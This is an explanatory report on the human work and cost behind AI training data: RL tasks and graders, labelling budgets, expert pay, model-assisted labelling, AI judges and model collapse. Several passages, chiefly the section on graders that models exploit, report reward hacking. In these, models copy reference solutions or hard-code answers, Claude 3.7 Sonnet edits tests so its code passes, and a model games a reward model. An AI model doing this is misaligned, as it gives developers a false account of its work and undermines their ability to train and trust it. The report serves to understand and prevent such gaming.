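A second accountant now does a blind solve, completing the task without seeing the reference solution. Suppose his total for Germany differs because he counted refunds by the date of the refund, while the first accountant counted them by the date of the sale. Both methods are reasonable, so the prompt was ambiguous, and the grader would have failed a good answer. She rewrites the prompt, and someone who has not seen the task repeats the blind solve.

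Finally, the team runs a model on the task several times and reads what it did. The model may have copied the reference solution from a folder, or typed the totals in as plain numbers, so that the table would not update if a sale changed. The programmer moves the reference file out of the model's reach and makes the grader change one sale to check whether the table updates. Then the team runs the model again, because the stricter grader may reject correct work. According to Foody, Mercor similarly scores ten attempts at a task and has software and human reviewers check whether the scores match the quality of the work.

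Programming tasks can skip much of this, because programmers often write tests for their own code. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated system that started with about 450,000 past code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards, among other conditions. Only 21,336 tasks survived, fewer than 5 per cent. Accountants' spreadsheets rarely come with automatic tests, so someone has to write the grader from scratch.

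### Why difficulty matters

A well-made task can still be useless if it is too hard or too easy for the model. A widely used RL method shows why. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, in which a model makes many attempts at the same task and the training program compares them:

adjustment = (score − group mean) / spread

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their mean. A positive adjustment makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a group of 64 attempts gives these adjustments:

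| Successes | Group mean | Spread | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.124 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 63 | 0.984 | 0.124 | +0.13 | −7.9 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all 64 attempts get the same score, each score equals the mean, so every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts the developer paid for.

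Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73 per cent. With 128 attempts it rises to about 92 per cent, but the computing time doubles.

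The same calculation shows why a blind solve is needed. A model that fails a task 64 times in a row may be facing an impossible task, or it may have been unlucky with one it can do 2 per cent of the time. If a second expert has already solved the task, the developer at least knows that a solution exists.

Scoring guides ease the problem because they allow partial credit. An attempt that meets 12 of 20 requirements scores higher than one that meets 9, so the model can learn from the difference even if neither attempt is fully correct.

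One drawback of dividing by the spread, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that it increases the adjustments on tasks where nearly every attempt gets the same score. In the table, a lone success receives about eight times the adjustment of a success in an evenly split group. If that lone success came from cheating, the training program pushes the model strongly towards cheating.

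Patel and Kourabi expect the leading developers to keep using variants of an older method, which compares each score with another model's forecast. But with this method too, once the forecasts are accurate, the model being trained learns little from a task it always fails.

Tasks also become less useful as the model learns to pass them. Interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model never passes with others that it passes 5 or 30 per cent of the time, since it may learn to pass the hardest ones later. They might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent, and the experts who wrote it then have to write a harder one.

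The number of tasks in a training set can understate the work behind it. The Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions and answers in one stage of training its Qwen model. Patel and Kourabi explain that each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and that the questions together had to cover many subjects. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and many trial attempts.

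### Graders that models exploit

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of a task was a grader that the model could not cheat. A model may search the web for a published solution, or look up a bug fix in a later version of the software project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass them. One founder said that it took "many many iterations" to check a task for such tricks.

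Graders need to be more accurate than ImageNet's labels did. A wrong label gave bad information about only one picture, whereas a grader with a loophole can reward the same trick in thousands of attempts, and RL makes the trick more common each time it works. The people who write the grader often don't think of the trick until a model has used it.

Some graders reward poor work even when the model has not obviously cheated. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that some of them are much better designed than others. Training a model only to pass tests does not favour the better designs. Adding points for good design requires someone or something to judge quality, a difficulty the tests were supposed to avoid.

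According to Patel and Kourabi, Anthropic greatly reduced cheating in Claude 4 by improving its training environments, making the scoring clearer and monitoring the model during training. Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that models had become less prone to cheating, but it remained their main concern.

### Hiring is easier than checking

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not especially hard, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said that knowledge of the profession and skill in prompting models mattered more than knowledge of machine learning when writing tasks, which means that many people besides engineers could write them. Mercor claims to accept only 1 or 2 per cent of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet, so plenty of people seem to want the work.

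New writers produce more tasks immediately, and someone has to check each one. Suppose 30 writers make 150 tasks a week and ten reviewers each have 30 hours to check them, which allows two hours per task. If the company triples the number of writers but keeps the same reviewers, each task gets 40 minutes. More reviewers would solve the problem, but they need to know the profession, understand how models exploit graders and apply the same standards as one another. A company can't usually hire people who already have all these skills, so experienced staff have to stop reviewing to train new reviewers.

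Collecting several votes on each image was practical for ImageNet because a vote took about half a second, but having five people solve a ten-hour task blind would take 50 hours of work. Reviewers may also have to recheck finished tasks when the company changes its scoring guide, or when a stronger model finds loopholes that the previous one missed.

Some contractors secretly use a language model to do their work. A researcher told Barber and Denain that this is one of the hardest things to control, along with keeping contractors motivated. The problem is unchecked work, since developers also use models openly. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, describes AI agents that build environments and refine the scoring guides. A model's answer can look convincing and still be wrong, so reviewers have to work through the task themselves to find the mistake.

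A communications expert whom Bianet interviewed under the pseudonym Victoria worked on a project that grew faster than its management. The client cut the time allowed for each task and tripled the workforce. The scoring guides kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks because too many people were competing for tasks. This is one anonymous account, but it describes a project with no shortage of experts.

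Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees build or sell environments, so they benefit if developers believe good tasks are scarce. But researchers at the newer AI developers, which use such tasks, made much the same complaints about quality. One founder said the only thing keeping his company from earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks to the required standard.

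## Does human data cost more than computing power?

In 2024, human data probably cost more than the computing power for the final training runs of the leading models. But final runs are only part of the computing power that developers pay for, and developers spend far less on human data than on computing power in total.

### Labelling revenue and final training runs

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared it with the total reported computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

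That revenue is only a rough guide to what these developers spent on human data. It includes labelling companies' work for other customers, such as makers of self-driving cars, which makes the total too high, but it leaves out annotators whom developers employ directly. The total for computing power has a bigger gap. According to Zhu and Kang's footnotes, it excludes the cost of building data centres and of the research before a final training run, including trial runs of smaller models.

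Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the increase in labelling costs largely to Mercor and do not expect such growth to continue. But Mercor was too small to have raised the whole industry's costs that much. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870m in 2024, while the research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor ended the year with annualised revenue of only $34.6m. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

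Two smaller cases give much higher ratios. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on computing to train MiniMax-M1 and used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14m, or 28 times as much as the computing. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price per example, the data would have cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

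Zhu and Kang assume that each human-labelled example costs $100, and point out that data would still cost more than computing in both cases if that price were ten times too high. But the price could be even more inflated than that, because a developer may instead reuse published problems or have another model write the answers. MiniMax did not report what it paid for its data. The data cost more than the computing only if the average example cost over $3.57, which is the $500,000 computing cost divided by 140,000 examples.

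### Compared with all R&D compute

The answer is almost the opposite if the comparison uses R&D compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1bn on RL environments in the following year. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19bn on R&D compute in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure. The $1bn is about 5 per cent of the $19bn.

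The two sums are for different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller one. If its R&D compute cost half as much as OpenAI's, environments would cost about 10 per cent as much as that compute. The $1bn was also only a plan, and it excluded other human data such as rankings and demonstrations. Even so, Anthropic's human data would have to cost many times more than $1bn to match its spending on computing power.

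Zhu and Kang's ratio is compatible with these figures. If final training runs account for a tenth of spending on R&D compute, labelling that costs 3.1 times as much as those runs costs 31 per cent as much as all R&D compute. Labelling would cost more than all R&D compute only if final runs accounted for over 32 per cent of that spending.

Labelling companies have grown a lot since 2024. Mercor's gross revenue was $614m in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that make general models. In a November post quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Foody gave Mercor's revenue as $3bn a year. That figure is the latest month's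 sales of $250m multiplied by 12, not Mercor's actual revenue for 2026. Annualised revenue at Handshake, a graduate job site that now also supplies people to train AI, rose from $550m in January to nearly $1bn, The Information reports.

Together, Mercor and Handshake were selling about $4bn of human data a year, about a fifth of the projected spending on R&D compute at OpenAI alone. Including Surge AI and Scale AI would raise the $4bn, but including Anthropic, Google and Meta would also raise the compute figure. Suppliers' revenue also excludes the data work that developers do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more" of this work, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans secret.

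Spending on human data may still be catching up with spending on compute. Mercor's annual rate tripled between February and October 2026, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to double in a year. If spending on human data started at 5 per cent of R&D compute spending and tripled every year while R&D compute spending doubled, the two would be equal after about seven years. But this projection extends the growth of one fast-growing supplier over a long period, and that supplier may have taken some of its sales from rivals.

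Some of the money spent on human data pays for computing. According to Foody, Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which don't include payments to contractors.

### What an hour of expertise costs

Most of what customers pay Mercor goes to the people who do the work. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the contractors' share at 60 to 70 per cent and the total at more than $4m a day. Two-thirds of the $614m would be about $409m in half a year. The contractors' share may fall, however. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to company documents summarised in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor expects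 a margin of 56 per cent by 2030, which would leave at most 44 per cent for contractors.

Pay varies widely by profession. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's advertised rates for doctors, lawyers and finance experts in September 2026. Mercor's own site lists rates for emergency physicians and software engineers, and Fortune (2026) found the lowest rate among the company's job postings.

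| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 |
| Emergency physicians | $100–200 |
| Finance experts | $60–180 |
| Lawyers | $60–150 |
| Software engineers | $70–110 |
| Bilingual experts | from $10 |

In one higher-paid listing, Mercor offered investment bankers $100 to $130 an hour to build a financial model of a company from its public filings and then write the guide for scoring an AI model's attempt at the same task.

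Most people who train AI earn much less than experts do. Dagens PS, using salary data that Mercor compiled, reports an industry average of $31 an hour, and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. It also cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that a company advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Dividing a developer's budget by an expert's hourly rate would therefore understate the hours of work it buys.

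Mercor may have to pay experts high rates to match what they earn elsewhere, in which case it could hire many more at a similar price. One doctor said that the hourly rate matched his pay as a doctor. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* instead attributes the high rates to a "genuine supply constraint", and Foody has said that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Such a shortage should push rates up, but the trend is unclear. Mercor's page for experts gave an average of $111 an hour in September, and a later version of its home page gives $91. A change in the kinds of work could explain the drop, and Foody has put the average at about $125.

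### Prices of tasks and environments

Developers often buy finished tasks instead of hours. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a price of $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex programming task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. If the expert earns $91 an hour and receives two-thirds of the price, a $200 task pays for about an hour and a half, and a $2,000 task for about 15 hours. That time has to cover writing the task, writing the grader and any blind solve. A ten-hour task with a full blind solve would cost about $2,700, which is above the usual range.

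Environments cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. If each copy is used for 300 tasks, the simple one adds about $67 per task and the Slack one about $1,000.

Two founders independently said that a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive rights to tasks or an environment. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $2,000 a task, the $1bn that Anthropic reportedly discussed would buy 500,000 tasks if none of it went on environments.

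### Why cheap tasks can waste compute

A developer also has to pay for the computing power a model uses to attempt each task. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimated this cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* and argued that developers should pay much more for the tasks themselves. The three founded Mechanize, which sells RL environments and tasks.

Their calculation starts with the length of an attempt. An average attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, takes about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, attempts at the latest training tasks already averaged about 100,000, and Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year. Erdil and colleagues therefore expected 500,000 tokens a year later. For the price, they used the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4. They assumed 64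 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

Developers often use the same task in several experiments and training runs. Five runs would cost 5 × $480 = $2,400 per task. With the 100,000-token attempts of 2025, five runs would cost $480 per task, which is why Erdil and colleagues thought that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient.

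They argue that data and computing power are complements, so saving on one wastes money spent on the other. The effect appears in the cost of each usable task:

cost per usable task = (price of a task + computing cost) / share of tasks that are usable

Suppose one supplier charges $200 per task and half of its tasks are usable, while another charges $1,500 and 90 per cent are usable. If the computing for each task costs $100, a usable task costs $600 in total with the first supplier and about $1,780 with the second. If the computing costs $2,400, the second supplier is cheaper, at about $4,330 per usable task compared with $5,200.

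The argument depends on how much paying more improves quality, which Erdil and colleagues did not measure. Developers can also discard some bad tasks before a full run. Eight trial attempts at a task would cost $60 at Erdil and colleagues' prices, and would often show whether the model always passes or always fails it. They are less useful for finding a loophole in the grader, because the model may discover it only after more training.

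The $2,400 may be too high as well. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price of tokens because a developer that trains a model could have sold the same computing power to customers. But the selling price includes profit, and a developer may not have customers for all its spare chips. If the real cost were a third of the price, the total would be $800.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain reported a usual price range of $200 to $2,000, the top of which barely reached that level. The predicted year still had several months to run, so it was too early to judge the prediction. Mechanize profits if developers believe the prediction, and Barber and Denain's warning about wasted compute relies on Mechanize's figure of $2,400.

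At those prices, computing for a task costs between 1.2 and 12 times as much as the task itself. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, estimated that MiniMax-M1's data cost 28 times as much as the computing. MiniMax spent about $3.57 on computing per example, while Mechanize expected $480 per task in a single run. Much of that difference probably comes from the length of the attempts. As models take on longer jobs, the computing cost per task rises too, so more expensive human data need not take a larger share of the budget.

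### Paying for pre-training text

Pre-training text would cost far more than any of this if developers had to pay people to write it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of replacing the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a trillion words cost $2.1bn.

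Even at this rate, the text for most of the models would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training them. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. The training costs cover hardware and energy and, for some models, staff pay. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose a low estimate. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its 15th edition cost $32m to produce, excluding printing.

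These sums are what Kandpal and Raffel think developers should pay. Developers have paid very little, because they copied most of the text from the internet, where people had written it for other reasons. Writing it took an enormous amount of labour, but that labour was already done, so its cost did not hold back pre-training.

A legal duty to pay for training text could change this. Publishers and the discussion site Reddit already sell licences to AI developers, and several copyright cases are in progress. Kandpal and Raffel compared the estimated cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The text would cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue for three. However, a developer that had to pay would probably buy less text and choose it more carefully. Authors could also license the same text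 to every developer, so no developer would need to pay the full cost of writing it.

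## How far can machines produce the labels?

Machines now produce nearly all the labels for some tasks, such as outlining objects in photographs or marking answers to mathematics problems. People still have to check the labels or build a system to check them, which often takes more skill than the labelling did.

### Captions in place of labels

Pre-training text cost developers little because people had already written it for other reasons. People had also captioned pictures, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used these captions to train CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with words. They searched public internet sources for 500,000 words and phrases and collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text. Much of the text attached to pictures is useless for training. When the team filtered an existing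 collection of 100 million photos for real English titles or descriptions, only 15 million remained, since many "titles" were file names assigned by cameras.

In each training step, CLIP processes 32,768 pictures, each paired with a text. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training makes the lists more similar for the true pairs and less similar for the billion or so wrong combinations. To sort pictures afterwards, a user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase that best matches each picture.

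OpenAI's CLIP correctly named 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures without using any of its 1.28 million training labels. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all of them. CLIP needed a lot of computing time instead, with one of its largest versions taking 12 days to train on 256 graphics chips.

CLIP did badly at spotting tumours in lymph nodes, recognising German traffic signs, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car, probably because captions seldom include such details. On most of the test collections, it also scored 10 to 25 per cent below a simple classifier trained on CLIP's own lists of numbers with the full set of labels. People's labels still improved accuracy, but a developer needed far fewer of them. With 16 labelled pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the simple classifier did as well as CLIP did without labels.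 Starting from CLIP, 16,000 labels therefore gave roughly the accuracy that ResNet-50 had reached with 1.28 million, 80 times as many.

### Choosing examples and writing rules

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples people label. A developer trains a model on a small labelled set, runs it on a large unlabelled one, and sends annotators the examples with the least certain predictions. The developer then retrains the model with the new labels and repeats the process.

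Active learning can reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which examples people label. Suppose a factory has 1,023 bolts lined up by length, and all the bolts beyond some unknown point are too long to use. Checking the middle bolt settles half the line, so an inspector who keeps checking the middle of what remains can find the cut-off in ten checks. Few real tasks are this orderly, and the savings are usually much smaller. Active learning also tends to save a smaller share of the labour than of the labels, because the examples that confuse a model include blurred and ambiguous ones, which take annotators longer and cause more disagreement.

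Experts can also write rules that label thousands of examples at once. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for combining such rules. One task was to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. An expert might write a rule that returns "true" if "causes" comes after the chemical and before the disease, "false" if the order is reversed, and nothing if the word is missing. Another might look up the pair in a database.

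Such rules are often wrong and contradict one another. Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree. In the simplest case, three rules label every example as true or false, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

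If the first and second rules agree on 74 per cent of examples, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Nobody has to label an example by hand to work this out. Snorkel uses a more general version that also allows for rules that tend to make the same mistakes. It then uses the combined labels to train a model that can handle examples none of the rules cover.

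In a user study, experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times as fast as with hand labelling, and the models performed 45.5 per cent better on average than those from seven hours of hand labelling. In other tests, Snorkel's results were on average within 3.6 per cent of those from large hand-labelled sets. Rules are also easier to revise than hand labels. Ratner and colleagues had seen projects relabel their data because the definition of a category changed, but an expert can often make such a change by editing a rule. Somebody who knows the subject still has to write the rules, and people still label a small set of examples for development and another for the final test.

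### Models propose and people correct

Few useful rules exist for tasks such as tracing the edge of a chair, but a model can propose a label and a person can correct it. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train SAM, a model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. Each outline, called a mask, marks every pixel that belongs to the object.

The project had three stages:

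| Stage | Who made the masks | Human time per mask | New masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Annotators, with SAM's help | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 4.3 million |
| Semi-automatic | Software did the obvious objects and annotators the rest | 34 seconds for the rest | 5.9 million |
| Automatic | SAM alone | None | 1.1 billion |

In the assisted stage, annotators clicked on an object, SAM generated a mask, and they corrected it with a digital brush and eraser. The researchers retrained SAM six times on the new masks, and as it improved, corrections took less time. In the semi-automatic stage, SAM outlined the obvious objects before annotators saw the pictures. Much as the sceptics would expect, this left annotators with the harder objects, and the time per mask rose back to 34 seconds.

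In the automatic stage, SAM generated masks at each point of a 32-by-32 grid over each picture. Software kept the masks that had high confidence scores and barely changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly, then removed duplicates. This stage produced 99.1 per cent of all masks.

At the speeds in the table, people spent roughly 72,000 to 96,000 hours on the first 10.2 million masks, about ten times as long as on the fine Cityscapes labels. Drawing all 1.1 billion masks at 14 seconds each would have taken over 4 million hours. Automation greatly reduced the labour per mask, but it first required one of the larger labelling projects of its time.

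To check the quality, professional annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks in 500 random pictures. In 94 per cent of cases, the corrected and original masks overlapped on more than 90 per cent of their combined area. Earlier studies had put the overlap between two people's outlines at 85 to 91 per cent. But the annotators started from SAM's masks instead of a blank picture, which probably raised the agreement. The comparison also could not measure how many objects SAM had missed.

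Model assistance has since sped up more specialised work too. *SAM 2* (2024) extended the method to video, keeping satisfactory automatic outlines and sending failures to annotators. *SurgSLOT* (2025) adapted that model to videos of operations. One annotator labelled 200 surgical instruments both ways, at 3 masks a minute by hand and 26 a minute with the model's help. A senior surgeon still reviews the results. If that review took ten seconds per mask, the total time per mask would fall from 30 seconds to about 12. The whole process would then be only about 2.4 times faster, although the annotator's part would be about nine times faster.

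### Training the checkers

Meta next automated much of the checking. SAM's masks had no names attached, but *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to find every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". For each picture, one AI model proposed phrases and another drew masks for them. Checkers then decided whether the masks were good and whether any matching object was missing. If any were missing, people corrected the masks.

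People checked the first 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases themselves. The researchers used these decisions to train AI verifiers, based on Meta's language model Llama 3.2, to do the same two checks. The verifiers took over the ordinary cases and roughly doubled the speed of labelling. People spent their time on the difficult cases, which probably explains why the gain was much smaller than in the automatic stage of the original SAM.

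The verifiers are useful because judging a mask is easier than drawing one. On a test of both recognising and outlining objects, SAM 3 scored 54.0 and people scored 72.8. Filtering SAM 3's output with the verifiers raised the score to 62.3, closing nearly half the gap.

Carion and colleagues also tested this in a new area. They kept pictures of food and drink out of the training of both SAM 3 and the verifiers, then compared three sets of labels for such pictures. Unchecked masks improved the model only a little. Masks checked by the AI verifiers improved it much more, and with enough of them the model matched one trained on labels corrected by people. Meta thus needed no new human labels for food and drink, but the verifiers had already learned from millions of human decisions about other pictures. In some other areas, the check for missing objects still needed a modest number of new human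 labels.

People's corrections also remained valuable for training the general model. Trained only on existing outside datasets, the model scored 23.7. Adding fully automatic labels raised the score to 32.8, and adding labels made by AI and people together instead raised it to 45.5. Using all three sources gave 47.4.

### Language models as judges

Checking a mask is a narrow task, but judging essays or medical advice requires understanding the subject. Developers increasingly use language models for this as well. The best-known method is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Researchers write principles, for example that an answer should not help someone commit a crime. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow these principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices can replace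 contractors' rankings in training a reward model. People still have to write the principles and check that the finished model behaves as they intended.

AI judges have biases that developers need to correct for. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's R1 model, describes how an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers. Because a judge may favour an answer for its position, DeepSeek had the model compare each pair four times, with the answers in a random order each time, and averaged the scores. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and made sure that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, since a judge may also favour longer answers. This left 66,000 pairs. If each comparison takes a minute, people would have needed 4,400 hours to compare those pairs four times each.

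These precautions have gaps. With four random orderings, one pair in eight appears in the same order every time, so averaging does nothing to remove the bias for that pair. Dropping close pairs removes the hardest judgements, on which Llama 2's reward model did little better than chance.

Repeated judgements help less if the judges make the same mistakes. Five independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time will reach a correct majority about 94 per cent of the time. If all five are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority may be right only 80 per cent of the time. The same problem arises when a model judges answers from a closely related model, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same text. A person with other knowledge or a test against the real world can reveal such an error, but more computing power does not.

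The model in training may also learn to exploit its judge. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to game the reward model. Reward models trained on human preferences have the same weakness.

### Answers that a program can check

Fixed rules are harder to exploit than a judge's opinion. DeepSeek used them to train R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model that learned to reason without human demonstrations. The training started from a pre-trained model and used only reinforcement learning. A program checked the mathematical answers and the code, and awarded points for correct answers and the right format, regardless of how the model had reached its answers.

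At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. At five minutes each, a person would need over 440,000 hours to mark them. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its own work, although nobody had shown it how.

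R1-Zero still depended on a lot of human work, most of it done for other purposes. Its pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Many of its training questions came from exams and competitions. DeepSeek had no access to the original tests for over 7,600 programming problems, so it had a model write new ones. It then checked the new tests against old solutions, discarding tests that failed correct programs and choosing ones that caught faulty programs.

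R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added back some human data. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, and a language model used these examples to rewrite more, which people then checked. The resulting set held only thousands of examples. Three of the tests that *DeepSeek-R1* reports show what the demonstrations changed:

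| Test | R1-Zero | After the first demonstrations | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| General answers (AlpacaEval) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and further reinforcement learning restored the lost skill. DeepSeek later trained the model on about 800,000 more examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems. A model wrote several solutions to each, and software kept the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and reused part of V3's training data. So the human demonstrations added little to the final mathematics score but mattered for making the model pleasant and useful.

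R1-Zero's method works only if a reliable checker exists. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it could not easily tell whether a proof was correct. Software can check proofs, but only those written in a formal language. For tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that large-scale human annotation mattered less than hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. But hard questions and reliable checkers can also take a lot of human work to produce.

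### Tasks written by models

Models can also write the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks it had set itself. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model must work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or infer the program from examples. Running the program in Python gives the correct answer.

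The training program also rewards the model for setting useful tasks:

reward for a task = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1

A task the model solves in half its attempts earns 0.5, and one it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. The formula therefore gives more reward to tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which human task writers have to find by trial and error.

Training on programming tasks that it set itself raised the average mathematics score of a model with 7 billion weights by 10.9 points. A similar model specialised in code gained 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues report that their system beat earlier ones by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and programming, even though the earlier systems had trained on tens of thousands of questions that people had collected. Larger models gained more, which suggests that the method had not reached its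 limit.

The "zero" in the title refers to the training tasks, not to human work in general. The model had already been pre-trained on human text, the researchers chose the three kinds of task, and Python provided a checker that is nearly always right. Legal memos have no similar checker. If a model writes both the memo task and the scoring guide, the same misunderstanding of the law can appear in both, and training will then reward the wrong answer.

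Automatically generated environments have the same problem on a larger scale. By 2026, developers were using agents to build whole environments, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.6. This works well when the answer comes with the task. For example, a program that generates a cipher puzzle already has the solution, and some past code changes on GitHub come with tests.

Suppose a model generates 10,000 office tasks and 5 per cent have a faulty grader. Experts could estimate the fault rate to within about 3 percentage points by checking 200 random tasks, which would take about 133 hours at 40 minutes each. But to find all 500 or so faulty graders, they might have to check every task, which would take over 6,600 hours. Software can narrow the search by flagging tasks where models disagree, but it will miss faults where all the models make the same mistake.

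### Training on model output

If models train on text and labels that other models produced, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues named this problem "model collapse" in 2023. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they described an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

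Rare cases can disappear from training data by chance. If something occurs once in 1,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of it about 37 per cent of the time. A model trained on that sample may never produce it. If it doesn't, later models that learn only from its output cannot learn the missing case either.

Random errors accumulate in a similar way. Suppose researchers measure 100 people whose heights vary by about 10 cm around the average. Their estimate of the average will typically be off by about 1 cm. A simple model now generates 100 artificial heights around the estimate, and the next model calculates a new average from those. If each model sees only the previous one's output, every round adds a new error of the same typical size. If each model sees all the data so far, including the original measurements, the batch added in round k makes up only 1/k of the total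 and its error has only 1/k of the effect. Random errors partly cancel, so the typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Generation | Typical error, latest output only | Typical error, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 2 | 1.4 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10 | 3.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 10.0 cm | 1.3 cm |

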